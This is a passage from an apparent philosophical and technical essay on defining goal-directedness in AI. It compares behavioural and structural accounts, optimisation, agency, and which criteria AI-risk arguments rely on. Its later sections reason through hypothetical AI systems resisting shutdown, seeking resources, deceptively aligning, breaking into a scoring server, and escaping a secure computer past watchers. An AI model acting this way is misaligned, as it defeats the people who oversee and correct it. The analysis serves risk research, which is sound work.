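Another number measures how well a simple mechanistic model predicts the system, so that we can compare it with the explainability of each goal. None of the numbers measures far-sightedness, or how far ahead the system looks, although the deduction for easy goals is smaller when random actions take longer to reach the goal.

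Suppose the charger is in cell 7 in one environment and cell 1 in another, and every robot starts in cell 4. We can ignore the deduction for easy goals, which is the same for all four robots. For the goal of reaching the charger, the planner scores 1 on both generalisation and efficiency. The rule-follower scores 0.5 on generalisation and 1 on efficiency, because failures don't count towards efficiency. The stumbler scores 1 on generalisation and about 0.5 on efficiency. The twitcher scores 0 on generalisation and has no efficiency score.

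If we give the two numbers equal weight, the rule-follower and the stumbler both average about 0.75. Any extra weight on generalisation puts the stumbler ahead, and any substantial extra weight on efficiency puts the rule-follower ahead. (The rule-follower's program might also be too short to meet Shimi's condition on complexity, but a difference of a few bits depends mostly on the programming language.)

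Shimi also suggested treating the goal with the highest generalisation score as the system's main goal if it leads by a wide margin, perhaps scoring twice as high as the next. Otherwise the system has no clear main goal.

A commenter objected to calling Shimi's numbers sufficient statistics. In statistics, a sufficient statistic contains everything in the data that bears on some question. For example, if we know that a hundred measurements come from a normal distribution, their mean and variance contain all the information the measurements provide about that distribution. Shimi had argued that his numbers were relevant to goal-directedness, but he had not shown that they captured everything relevant to it.

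The same commenter thought the formulas were ad hoc. The explainability formula subtracts the value of the chosen action from the value of the best action, then divides by the value of the best. If the best action is worth 10 and the chosen one 8, the result is 0.2. Adding 90 to every value leaves the system's preferences unchanged but lowers the result to 0.02. The commenter expected such formulas to work as rough proxies until someone used them as targets, at which point a system could score well by exploiting their arbitrary features.

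Shimi first replied that he had no proof that the numbers were sufficient. He had meant that they seemed enough to discuss most questions about goals, and that a definite claim would give researchers something to test. After a private conversation, he accepted the objection. He compared the requirements for a formula to a set of equations and agreed that presenting one solution as the right one is misleading if there may be many others. He then began looking for arguments that would leave only one formula for each property.

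His view of behaviour also changed. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he called many of his ideas on the subject from the previous year "confused and confusing". They included his defence of clarifying the concept of goal-directedness solely in terms of behaviour, which could give the impression that researchers should never use what they know about a system's internals.

The commenter's example supplies one of the equations Shimi was looking for. It requires that a score stay the same when we add a constant to all the values. His own formula fails this requirement and MEG meets it. But many other formulas would meet it too, and it doesn't help us decide how heavily to weigh generalisation against efficiency.

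## How goal-directedness differs from optimisation and agency

People often use "goal-directedness", "optimisation" and "agency" to mean the same thing. Because no single number captures goal-directedness, one might want to replace it with a related but better-defined concept, and the other two are the obvious candidates.

### Two kinds of optimisation

AI researchers often use "optimisation" to mean internal search, a process inside a system that compares options against an objective and picks the best one it finds. Training a neural network is also a search, for a network that scores well. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the trained network might itself run a search, and that its objective might differ from the one its designers intended. They expected training to favour such networks if it favours simple ones, since a short search routine can replace a long list of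 responses. They also used these networks as their model of a goal-directed system, partly because a system that searches should generalise better.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* instead looks at what happens in the world. It defines an optimising system as a physically closed system that contains both the optimiser and what it optimises. The system tends towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. In the corridor example, the optimising system is the planner and the corridor, and the target states are those with the robot at the charger.

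One example in *The ground of optimization* is a computer that works out the square root of 2 by improving a guess. The computer needs a function that is lowest at the answer, such as (*x*² − 2)², which is lowest at √2 and −√2. It then moves its guess downhill in proportion to the slope, for instance by the rule

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* − 0.05 · 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

The guesses start at 1 and continue with 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, approaching 1.4142. If a fault changes the guess to 1.8, the next guess is 1.354 and the computer recovers. If a fault changes it to 5, the next guess is −18, the one after that is over 1,000, and the guesses never return to 1.4142. Flint says that an optimising system "dies" when it goes beyond its rim like this.

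Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes selection, which can try many options and keep the best, from control, which gets only one attempt. A guided missile is an example of control because it can't fly several courses and keep the one that hit. Internal search is a form of selection, while Flint's definition covers both selection and control.

Four cases show how the two kinds of optimisation relate to goal-directedness.

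| Case | Internal search? | Optimising system? | Goal-directed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, together with the room | Barely, for Dennett; no, if planning is necessary |
| Growing tree | No | Yes, together with its surroundings | Hardly |
| Gradient descent for √2 | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Planner facing a ramp too steep for its motors | Yes | Not towards the charger | Yes, if trying is enough |

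Internal search doesn't make a system goal-directed. Saying that a computer wants to find √2 predicts only where its guesses will end up, while the rule for generating the guesses is just as short and predicts every one of them. Shah's program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A also isn't goal-directed.

Whether a system must search to be goal-directed depends on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues build search into their model of goal-directed systems, and Ngo's account requires planning. Dennett counts a thermostat as goal-directed, though it doesn't compare options. If we require internal search, we have to reject behavioural accounts such as Dennett's.

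Not all optimising systems have goals either. A tree grows towards much the same form from many starting points and can recover from losing a branch, but it does poorly on several of the five criteria. A robot that steps at random in the corridor is an even clearer case. It always reaches the charger eventually, and its run ends there. The robot and the corridor together so tend towards one state from every starting cell, although the robot favours neither direction.

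The last row of the table is a counterexample to Flint's view that all goal-directed systems are optimising systems. Suppose the ramp lies between cells 5 and 6. The planner works out the path to the charger, steps into cell 5 and pushes against the ramp forever. If a visitor carries the robot back to cell 2, it returns to the ramp. The robot and the corridor therefore form an optimising system whose target is a robot stuck in cell 5, which is not the planner's goal.

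These inclusions fail because internal search is defined by how a system chooses, regardless of the result, while Flint's definition depends on the result and not on which part of the system caused it. To identify the responsible part, a commenter on Flint's post suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment produces an optimising system for that task's target. This criterion singles out the robot, but the robot that steps at random still meets it.

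### The cybernetic account and the marble in the bowl

Flint's definition resembles one that philosophers have debated since the 1940s. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow linked purposeful behaviour to negative feedback, in which the results of a system's behaviour restrain what it does next. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating off once the room is warm enough. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises the theories that followed in two conditions:

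- Plasticity: the system reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
- Persistence: within limits, the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome.

A hunting falcon meets both conditions, and so does a heat-seeking missile. The theory was meant to cover animals and machines without referring to minds or purposes. It also makes the designer's intentions irrelevant. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could be organised so as to kill innocent people even if its designer never intended this.

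One difficulty is that goal-directed systems can fail. A machine with badly adjusted feedback may overshoot its target every time and never settle. A cat may crouch in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges, and its crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. The natural remedy is to consider what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. The behavioural definitions in AI do this by referring to a system's whole policy. Tugby argues that the most obvious versions of this remedy either face counterexamples or become empty, and explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that we can't reduce to anything simpler.

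Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, objects instead that the conditions count far too many systems as goal-directed. A marble in a bowl is both plastic and persistent, because it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns if someone pushes it. So is a pendulum coming to rest. Bedau also notes that this account would assign the wrong goal to a defective system, as it does to the planner at the ramp.

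The philosopher Ernest Nagel and other defenders of the cybernetic approach thought marbles and pendulums were too simple to count as goal-directed. Bedau considers six extra conditions that might exclude them.

| Extra condition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band meets it, since temperature changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it |
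| The restoring forces are coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood, because each responds to the blood separately |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbances | It excludes most real goal-directed systems, whose responses match the disturbances |
| The same, except for any match that the system itself brings about | The marble meets it, because it no longer returns if someone breaks the bowl |
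| The link between disturbance and response is not simple and direct | A pendulum whose length depends on traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge meets it |

Bedau concludes that goal-directedness depends on benefit, not complexity. He argues that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom needn't benefit anything, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker. If a creature kept its balance using an organ that contained a marble in a bowl, that marble would move exactly as before but would be part of a goal-directed system. The beneficiary must also have interests of its own. Water is good for a plant but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool can't exist without it.

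This works well for organs but less well for machines. Bedau says that the speed governor of a steam engine benefits the people who use the engine. If the engine keeps running after they abandon the factory, the governor benefits nobody but still regulates the speed. It would be odd to say that it had therefore lost its goal. An AI system could likewise pursue something of no value to anyone, including itself.

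The explainability criterion excludes the marble without relying on the idea of value. We can predict the marble's whole path from gravity and the shape of the bowl, but from "it wants to be at the bottom" we can predict only where it will stop. The generalisation criterion also counts against the marble. If we put a high enough ridge around the bottom of the bowl, the marble comes to rest against it, whereas a hungry woodpecker would go round. The same reasoning applies to finding the square root of 2, since the function (*x*² − 2)² is shaped like a bowl around the answer and the guess moves down its side.

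### Behaviour or structure?

The thermostat divides the accounts because they disagree about whether it matters what happens inside a system. Before the 2021 review, Shimi had argued that it doesn't:

1. We want to know how goal-directed an AI system is in order to predict how safe and how competitive it will be.
2. Safety and competitiveness depend only on what the system does.
3. If two systems behaved identically but differed in goal-directedness, this difference would not help us predict either property.
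4. Goal-directedness should therefore depend only on behaviour.

By "behaviour" Shimi meant everything a system would do in every possible environment, which nobody could observe in full. He agreed that in practice we have to examine a system's source code or other internal structure. But he regarded that structure as a way to work out how goal-directed a system is, not as part of the definition.

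One reader compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether he will punch us, even though anger and punching don't match one to one. Of two equally angry people, one may be tired and go to bed. The reader added that anger would be hard to define by behaviour, since people can pretend to be angry or imagine a punch they never throw. Shimi replied that if we care only about being punched, the difference between real and pretended anger doesn't matter when both would lead to the same actions in every situation.

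Another reader objected that Shimi had the causal order wrong, because goal-directedness produces behaviour, and behaviour makes a system safe or dangerous. In the same way, an infection produces a cough, but a doctor who wants only to predict coughing has no reason to define the infection as a set of coughs. This reader also thought the concept matters most for understanding people, because an AI can do what humans want only if humans want things. Shimi accepted the criticism about causal order but not the focus on people, since his questions were about goal-directed AI. He still favoured a behavioural definition, though he admitted he had no conclusive argument for it.

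A further objection was that nobody will ever meet two generally intelligent systems that behave identically in every situation but think differently, because only an impossibly large lookup table could match such a system's behaviour without doing similar thinking. Internal structure is more informative in the cases we do meet. For example, the network that AlphaGo uses to evaluate positions plays Go well even without search. We might struggle to tell it from the full program by watching them play, but knowing which one searches would help us predict their moves in positions we haven't seen.

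Step 2 is also weak because developers keep changing AI systems. Suppose the planner and a lookup table have exactly the same policy. An engineer may need to change only one line to send the planner to a different destination, but she would have to rewrite the table entry by entry. A system's safety after such a change depends on its structure, even if the structure made no difference to its behaviour before. Shimi's conclusion holds for a finished system in a world we can describe completely, but developers rarely work with such systems.

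### Goals as mechanisms

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* offers a structural definition to set beside the behavioural ones. A system is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The essay adapts four of the five criteria accordingly:

- Restricted goal space: the part of the mechanism that holds the goal is fairly compact.
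- Explainability: describing the system in terms of a goal helps us predict its internal structure.
- Generalisation: the optimisation process can achieve the goal in a broad range of environments.
- Efficiency: a more goal-directed system pursues its goal more efficiently.

The essay omits far-sightedness because the only internal difference between a near-sighted system and a far-sighted one may be the discount factor. On this view, the far-sighted system is more dangerous but no more goal-directed.

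The essay also conjectures that systems that behave as if they had goals will usually have the matching mechanism, at least if the goals are complicated enough and the environments varied enough. Its comparison with finite automata suggests why. A deterministic version of a nondeterministic automaton with 20 states may need about a million states. Similarly, a lookup table that matched the planner in many different corridors would have to be enormous, so a small system that copes with all of them is probably not a lookup table.

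Such a system could still rely on rules of thumb. One program may solve mazes using good heuristics and another using systematic search, and the essay leaves open how much the heuristics can achieve. Shimi replied that the two programs would behave differently in some maze, and that they look alike only because we have tested them in a few mazes. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently general agent contains a model of its environment, but it doesn't show that the agent searches through that model.

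Carlsmith doubts that trained networks will have such a clean division between a goal and what pursues it. He thinks their goal-directedness may be messy, with goals, beliefs and abilities tangled together. He relates the messy kind to "sphex-ish" behaviour, which looks purposeful until circumstances change a little. The term comes from a digger wasp known for repeating its nesting routine whenever someone moves its prey.

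Humans use both explicit reasoning and heuristics. Given an unfamiliar task, people can often work out how to do it and succeed at the first attempt, which suggests that they can apply their reasoning to almost any purpose. But someone may also walk past a jar of cookies and take one without having decided to. A bond trader whose experience has given her the right instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, although the same instincts might fail her in another market. Carlsmith therefore expects AI systems that handle varied tasks to reason more explicitly, and those that must be fast within a narrow range to rely more on heuristics.

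In a messy system, a change of goal may also change what the system can do. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob has good reason to do the job well, but his distress will slow him down. If goals and abilities were cleanly separated, the two should do equally well.

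The messy cases are difficult for a structural definition. If goal-directedness requires a compact goal and a distinct optimisation process, people may lack it for much of the day, even though they are the standard example of beings with goals. A behavioural definition accommodates these cases easily, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour would persist if one of the heuristics changed.

### Looking for goals inside trained systems

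*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines both what an agent does and what its activations contain. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to cross a fully visible grid. The grids were between 7 and 15 cells wide, with six densities of obstacles. The paper compares the agent's moves with those of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The agent made more mistakes in larger grids and among more obstacles, and its behaviour was less stable when it was far from the goal.

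A complete search for the shortest path would not make more mistakes as the distance grows. A search that looks only a few steps ahead might make these mistakes, but so might an agent that follows rules of thumb or has a poor grasp of where the obstacles are. The probes that the researchers trained on the agent's activations can help test the last possibility, since they detect what information the agent has. But information about the goal is not evidence of search, because even a simple robot that turns towards any charger it sees must register where the charger is. To show that the agent searches, we would have to find several candidate moves represented inside it and show that it compares them before it acts.

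A goal-directed system may not represent its goal explicitly. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice learned the general structure of a task. At each step, the mice's brain activity encoded how far they had progressed towards a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the mice didn't need to represent the goal to reach it, and that researchers who look for stored goals in AI systems may not find any. This seems too pessimistic. Progress is always towards something, so a researcher who finds a record of progress can ask what would make that record show that the task was complete.

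Researchers can measure a system's internals without using a structural definition of goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera trained their classifier on a model's internal activations, yet they say their definition still relies on Dennett's intentional stance. We can learn something about how a model came about or what it will do by finding a pattern in its activations, but this doesn't establish that the pattern is a goal.

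Interventions could provide stronger evidence than probes, because a system may contain information that doesn't affect what it does. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, proposes intervention tests for stored goals. In the corridor, the planner, unlike the rule-follower, has a record of the charger's position, which we could overwrite by replacing cell 7 with cell 1. If the robot then walks left to an empty cell, the record was guiding it. If it looks around and corrects the record, it also protects the information against disturbance.

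A thermostat would pass the first part of this test, because turning the dial changes the stored temperature and the heating adjusts to match. So a system can have a stored goal that controls its behaviour without performing any internal search. Structural accounts that require both a goal and a search need separate evidence for each.

### Goals without agents and agents without goals

"Agency" has an even wider range of meanings than "optimisation". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook describes several types of agent and calls only some of them goal-based. Ngo uses "agency" and "goal-directedness" interchangeably. His six traits, which come in degrees, describe how an advanced AI might come to pursue goals.

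| Trait | What the system does | Does the corridor planner have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | No |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Yes, within the corridor |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Yes |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | No |
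| Coherence | Acts as a unified whole to carry out the plan it judges best | Yes |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | Yes, if the charger moves |

The planner is therefore an agent to some degree. The list sets a high standard for full agency, because a system could meet the generalisation and efficiency criteria very well without knowing that it exists.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde wanted a definition of agency that would also suit biology and cognitive science. In *Defining Agency* (2009), they describe an agent as "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" within an environment, and they set three conditions:

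- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, and in doing so it defines what its environment is.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively and repeatedly adjusts how it interacts with that environment.
- Normativity: these adjustments can succeed or fail by some norm.

Under one account of agency, very simple proto-organisms are agents because they regulate their exchanges with the environment in ways that keep them going. A person with an involuntary tremor is not acting as an agent, because the tremor can hardly be said to succeed or fail by the person's own norms.

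An objective imposed from outside doesn't satisfy the third condition, because the norm has to come from the system itself. A cell that stops taking in nutrients falls apart, so its continued existence sets a standard for what it does. The planner seeks the charger only because an engineer wrote its program. If she rewrote it to make the robot avoid chargers, the robot would succeed equally well by the new standard, even as its battery ran down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore say that a system that merely optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency.

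Training makes it harder to distinguish imposed goals from a system's own. The CoinRun agent's designers rewarded it for reaching the coin, but it learned to go to the right, a goal nobody had imposed. Going to the right did nothing to keep the agent in existence, though, so it would not count as the agent's own norm in the biological sense.

Both this definition and Bedau's require more than the right kind of movement, but they differ on artefacts. Bedau allows a steam engine's governor to belong to a goal-directed system because it benefits the engine's users, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the users' purposes can't make the governor an agent. Their definition separates agency from goal-directedness. A proto-organism can be an agent with no foresight and little ability to generalise, while a chess program can pursue victory very effectively without being an agent.

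Groups raise the same problem on a larger scale. Ngo thinks a collective could be more agentic than any of its members, and Drexler expects superintelligence to appear in distributed systems before anyone builds it as a single agent. Suppose a hundred AI services, each doing only its own task, together run a company that steadily increases its profits and finds new markets when old ones close. The company adapts its behaviour to a goal that perhaps none of the services has. It is much less clear whether the company also has individuality, since its owners can add or remove services at any time, and an observer could predict its pursuit of profit without knowing where the company ends and its suppliers begin.

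## Which criteria the arguments about AI risk need

A company run by a hundred AI services could do great harm even if it has no clear boundary and doesn't count as an agent. To assess such dangers, we need a concept of goal-directedness that fits the arguments for expecting harm, even if it conflicts with some intuitions about what the word means. Those arguments depend on some of the five criteria much more than on others.

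### Two arguments for expecting danger

The Misspecified Goal argument takes up a single sentence in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. With its unstated premises added, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Very intelligent AI systems will have goals and make long-term plans to achieve them.
2. These goals will often differ, at least slightly, from what people wanted.
3. A system with a slightly wrong goal will make plans that people would want to stop.
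4. The system will be capable enough to carry out its plans anyway.
5. It will therefore work against people, who may be unable to prevent it.

Premise 3 needs the most support. A machine that makes coffee two degrees too hot is a nuisance, but it is hard to see why it would work against people.

Stephen Omohundro had offered a reason in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". He imagined a robot built only to play chess and argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. His argument has this form:

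1. A system has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve the goal best.
2. Some things help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation, having more resources, becoming more capable and keeping the goal unchanged.
3. The system can work this out and has some way of getting these things.
4. Nothing else it cares about outweighs them.
5. It will therefore try to get them, whatever its final goal is.

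If Omohundro is right about instrumental subgoals, a goal-directed coffee machine has the same reason as any other goal-directed system to stop people from switching it off, and the size of the original error in its goal hardly matters.

A later version of the argument, the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, makes more of its assumptions explicit. It relies on six, which together imply that a sufficiently advanced agent "planning over the long-term toward a goal in an unknown environment" would kill everyone. It puts the probability of such a catastrophe above 35 per cent. If the catastrophe required all six assumptions and each was equally likely given the ones before it, each would need a probability of about 84 per cent for the overall probability to reach 35 per cent.

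The essay's description of the agent mentions a goal, a long timescale and an unfamiliar environment, which correspond to three of the five criteria. The phrase "sufficiently advanced" covers a fourth, competence. The description doesn't mention the fifth, which is whether anyone could explain the agent's behavior by its goal.

### Goals that benefit from resources

Premise 2 of Omohundro's argument is false unless the goal space is restricted. If every utility function counts as a goal, having a goal gives a system no particular reason to seek anything. For example, the twitcher already gets the highest possible score under the utility function that rewards only its own run, so it has no use for extra resources. A system that sits still while someone shuts it down also maximises some function of this kind.

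Omohundro's argument applies to goals that more resources would help achieve, which is a different restriction from the one Shah's intuitions suggest. Shah didn't want "pick actions that start with the letter A" to count as a goal. But a system that tries to produce as many outputs beginning with A as it can over the next century would benefit from more computers, a reliable power supply and people who leave it alone. Omohundro's argument applies to this system as well as it would to one with a more sensible aim. A musician who wants to play one song from beginning to end has an ordinary goal, but he has little use for more resources once he has an instrument and a few free minutes.

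If we defined goals in the risk arguments as aims that extra resources and continued operation would help achieve, Omohundro's conclusion would be true almost by definition. We would then need a different argument to establish whether AI systems will have goals in this narrower sense.

### Adapting to resistance

The arguments also need generalisation, because people change a system's circumstances when they resist it. If the rule-follower were a bulldozer that always drives east, it could flatten a town, but people could stop it by digging a deep trench or waiting for it to run out of fuel. A bulldozer that worked like the planner would drive round the trench and look for more fuel. Premise 4 of the Misspecified Goal argument is plausible only for a machine that can adapt in this way.

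For the risk arguments, a test of generalisation should cover the changes people would make to stop or correct the system. A robot that gets past every guard but can't find a relocated charger is more dangerous than one that finds the charger but can't get past any guard, even if the two are equally adaptable by some general measure.

The system doesn't have to generalise in the way its designers intended. The CoinRun agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, but it kept its skill at avoiding obstacles. The Misspecified Goal argument is about capable systems that generalise like this. An agent whose skill had failed along with the intended goal would have been much less dangerous.

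### A dangerous system that nobody can explain

Commenting on a draft of the 2021 review, Shah said its discussion of explainability was a reasonable account of what people mean by goal-directed behaviour. But he wanted a definition that would help us understand AI risk, and he didn't think the resulting one could help much with that.

A hypothetical case supports him. Suppose a system runs a chemical plant and tries to give the products a property that people have no concept of. The engineers see temperatures rise and fall without any apparent pattern, and their most accurate model is a table of past settings. To produce more of this property, the system begins to take over other plants. The engineers could not predict its behavior from any goal they could state, but Omohundro's argument and the Misspecified Goal argument still apply to it.

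Explainability matters more to the people who make the arguments. Carlsmith points out that most discussion of AI alignment assumes we can predict the behaviour of certain advanced AIs well by treating them as if they were pursuing goals. Nobody has observed a superintelligent machine, so people who expect one to resist being switched off suppose that it has a goal and work out what would serve that goal. If this method predicts badly, the machine may still be dangerous, but the arguments no longer give us a reason to think so.

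The prediction needn't be detailed. In Shah's example, he can't predict the moves that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would make against him, but he can predict that Carlsen would win. The Misspecified Goal argument similarly includes a prediction of who will prevail, but not how. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* warns that systems that robustly pursue preferred states may become difficult to predict, although the explainability criterion requires their goals to make them more predictable. These claims are compatible because an observer may know which state such a system will reach without knowing what it will do to get there.

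The review also defended the relevance of explainability by arguing that a system we can explain by its goals behaves in ways that fit basic human intuitions. Our intuitions are better calibrated for such systems, it argued, so we should give more credence to scenarios that involve them. This defence is weak because those intuitions come from experience with people and animals, and they can mislead us badly about machines, as they did the users who grew attached to ELIZA.

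### A short-sighted system

The review mentions two reasons besides instrumental subgoals why alignment researchers value far-sightedness. One is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards. The other is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. According to the review, Goodhart's law threatens humanity's survival only when strong optimisation continues for a long time.

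A simple calculation shows how much patience can matter. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 every second until an engineer switches it off after ten seconds. The robot can block the switch for good, but this takes its first two seconds, in which it earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ, blocking the switch costs it 1 + γ and gains it all the rewards from the eleventh second onwards:

γ<sup>10</sup> + γ<sup>11</sup> + γ<sup>12</sup> + … = γ<sup>10</sup> / (1 − γ).

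| Discount factor | Cost of blocking the switch | Gain from blocking the switch | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.49 | Blocks the switch |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.002 | Keeps earning and lets the engineer switch it off |

The impatient robot has a goal, pursues it as well as possible and understands what the switch does, but it gives too little weight to the eleventh second. If the engineer already has a hand on the switch and the robot can push it away without losing any time, the impatient robot will also push. Short-sightedness removes the reason for preparations that take a long time to help with the goal, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions that help immediately.

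An AI system with a narrow, near-term goal can still cause harm. Suppose an AI agent is taking a cybersecurity test and wants only to find out how the scoring works. If the scoring program is on another company's server, the agent has a reason to break in at once, even if it cares about nothing that happens after the test.

Such a break-in would not be a takeover, however. To gain lasting control over people, a system would normally have to give up something now for an advantage later. The risk arguments therefore need far-sightedness only for their most extreme conclusions. They also need a weaker condition than the review's criterion, under which timescales grow with goal-directedness. A goal that extends ten years ahead may be enough for a catastrophe, and extending it to a thousand years would add little danger. Carlsmith's schemers likewise need goals that reach beyond the training episode,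 but it doesn't matter much how far beyond.

### An inefficient but capable system

Suppose a system tries to break out of a secure computer, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. If it can keep trying, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of escaping within fifty attempts. By the efficiency criterion, it is much less goal-directed than a system that nearly always escapes at the first attempt, but the result is almost the same for the people outside.

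This changes if failures attract attention. Let each failed attempt have a 20 per cent chance of alerting someone who shuts the system down for good. If *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the probability that the system ever gets out is

*p* / (*p* + 0.2 · (1 − *p*)).

For *p* = 0.1, this is about 36 per cent. For a more efficient system with *p* = 0.9, it is about 98 per cent. The risk arguments therefore require only that the system be efficient relative to its opposition. An inefficient system is dangerous if nobody is watching it, or if the people watching it are even slower.

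The arguments always require enough ideal accomplishment. The review's minimum is too low for premise 4 of the Misspecified Goal argument, which requires the system to overcome resistance. A weak chess player is no threat to Carlsen, however much she wants to win. We can leave this extra ability out of the definition of goal-directedness and state it as a separate premise, as the essay with the six assumptions does with the phrase "sufficiently advanced" agent.

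### One word in several premises

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace objects that the argument for AI risk may use "goal-directedness" in different senses in different premises, so it could fail even if each premise is plausible. Economic pressure, the dynamics of training and coherence arguments may each favour some kind of goal-directedness. But to conclude that most possible goals would be very bad, the argument needs the kind that implies "a zealous drive to control the universe", and it is unclear whether any of the three favours that kind.

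The criteria help show where the meanings of "goal-directed" may differ. A business that buys an AI system wants it to finish its work quickly and to cope when circumstances change, which gives developers a reason to build systems that do well on efficiency and generalisation. Shah described another such reason, that goal-directed systems are the best candidates we know of for solving problems in new and perhaps superhuman ways. But a business has no obvious reason to want a system that cares what happens after the work is done. Coherence arguments concern consistency and don't determine what a system is consistent about.

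Ignoring the difference can make the danger seem much more likely than the premises justify. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed in the commercial sense, and a 90 per cent chance that systems with the zealous drive would be disastrous. Multiplying these gives an 81 per cent chance of disaster, but only if systems that are goal-directed in the commercial sense always have the zealous drive too. If they have it 30 per cent of the time, the chance is about 24 per cent.

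Grace's objection leaves open how large the missing number is. A defender of the risk arguments could say that businesses will also want AI systems to run long projects, or perhaps whole companies, and that training for such work may instil long-term goals. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs its own evidence, separate from evidence that useful systems will be goal-directed in the weaker sense.

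### Where should a definition start?

If the arguments about AI risk use only some of the criteria, researchers might save effort by starting from those arguments. Kokotajlo suggested something like this in response to the review. He worried that testing definitions against philosophical intuitions might exclude some that work well in the risk arguments. He thought intuitions should guide the search for a definition but not serve as a test it must pass.

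Shimi originally planned to use two approaches: a "forward" one, starting from intuitions about goal-directedness and looking for a definition, and a "backward" one, starting from arguments about AI risk and looking for the property they used. He hoped the two would converge, but he gradually lost interest in the backward approach and explained why after Kokotajlo's comment.

Shimi's test case was the paper in which Omohundro argues, for example, that an AI system will want to improve itself. Shimi asked which feature of goal-directedness this argument uses and found only that a goal-directed system does things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal. The argument that an AI system will want to become more rational uses the same feature, and he thought Omohundro's other arguments do too. But this feature, which he reached by the backward approach, is just the intuition that the forward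 approach started from and was trying to make precise.

Shimi gave up on the backward approach too early. Omohundro's arguments all assume a system that tries to reach its goal, but they don't rely on every intuition about what that means. Removing one criterion at a time shows that a system can be dangerous even if nobody can explain its behavior by its goals, or if it isn't very efficient. Shimi would not have found these differences by asking only what all the arguments have in common.

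Shimi planned to propose a definition, test it against philosophical intuitions and then test it against the arguments about risk. He admitted that some other concept, unrelated to goal-directedness, might turn out to connect those arguments, and he called his choice of starting point a bet. He thought Shah had a similar plan but might give more weight to the final test, which Shah confirmed. Shimi also suspected that Kokotajlo's position was close to his own, and that Kokotajlo was only asking for the research to produce whatever makes the risk arguments work, without saying how to organise it. The two soon found that they mostly agreed, since neither required a definition to fit every intuition.

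Ngo doubted that there were two separate approaches, because anyone who starts from intuitions has to choose which ones. Relying only on intuitions about people would miss important ideas, and intuitions about superintelligent machines already come from thinking about risk. He also didn't expect to find a fundamental property behind the word, since philosophers have no formal definition of tables or democracy either. He preferred to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits and ask which are useful to include. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering.

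Ngo counted his own approach as a backward one and described it in four steps:

1. People could build artificial general intelligence that is dangerous in a way that intuitively involves something like agency.
2. Dangerous systems of this kind would share certain ways of thinking, such as making long-term plans and pursuing instrumental subgoals.
3. By studying these, researchers can identify traits that add a lot to the danger but little to what the system can do.
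4. They can then try to design training that prevents those traits from arising.

This is why Ngo wanted to study how goal-directedness emerges in training. He distinguished two kinds of definition. The first helps us predict how a system will behave from how its developers trained it, before anyone has observed it. The second helps us predict an existing system's behaviour from its past behaviour. Only the first kind could help developers learn what to avoid before a dangerous system exists. Shimi didn't accept the distinction, because he thought a definition based on explainability could also apply to behaviour nobody has observed yet.

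Shimi conceded the main point. He had been losing confidence in his division into forward and backward approaches, and he said Ngo's reply had put it "out of its misery". He still thought there was probably a core concept of goal-directedness, close to the human kind, which researchers should find first and then adapt to AI alignment. He took this method from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who starts from a core idea of knowledge or causation and adjusts its mathematical form to suit the problem. Shimi also thought nobody had yet completed Ngo's third step.

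The criteria help identify a trait that satisfies the third step. Generalisation is a poor candidate, because a system that can't adapt is safer but much less useful. Far-sightedness is a better one. A system can help write a program this afternoon almost as well if it has no goals for next year, and without such goals it loses most of its reasons to gather resources or avoid being switched off. But some of the most valuable tasks, such as managing a company, may require the foresight that makes a system dangerous.

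### Danger without a consistent goal

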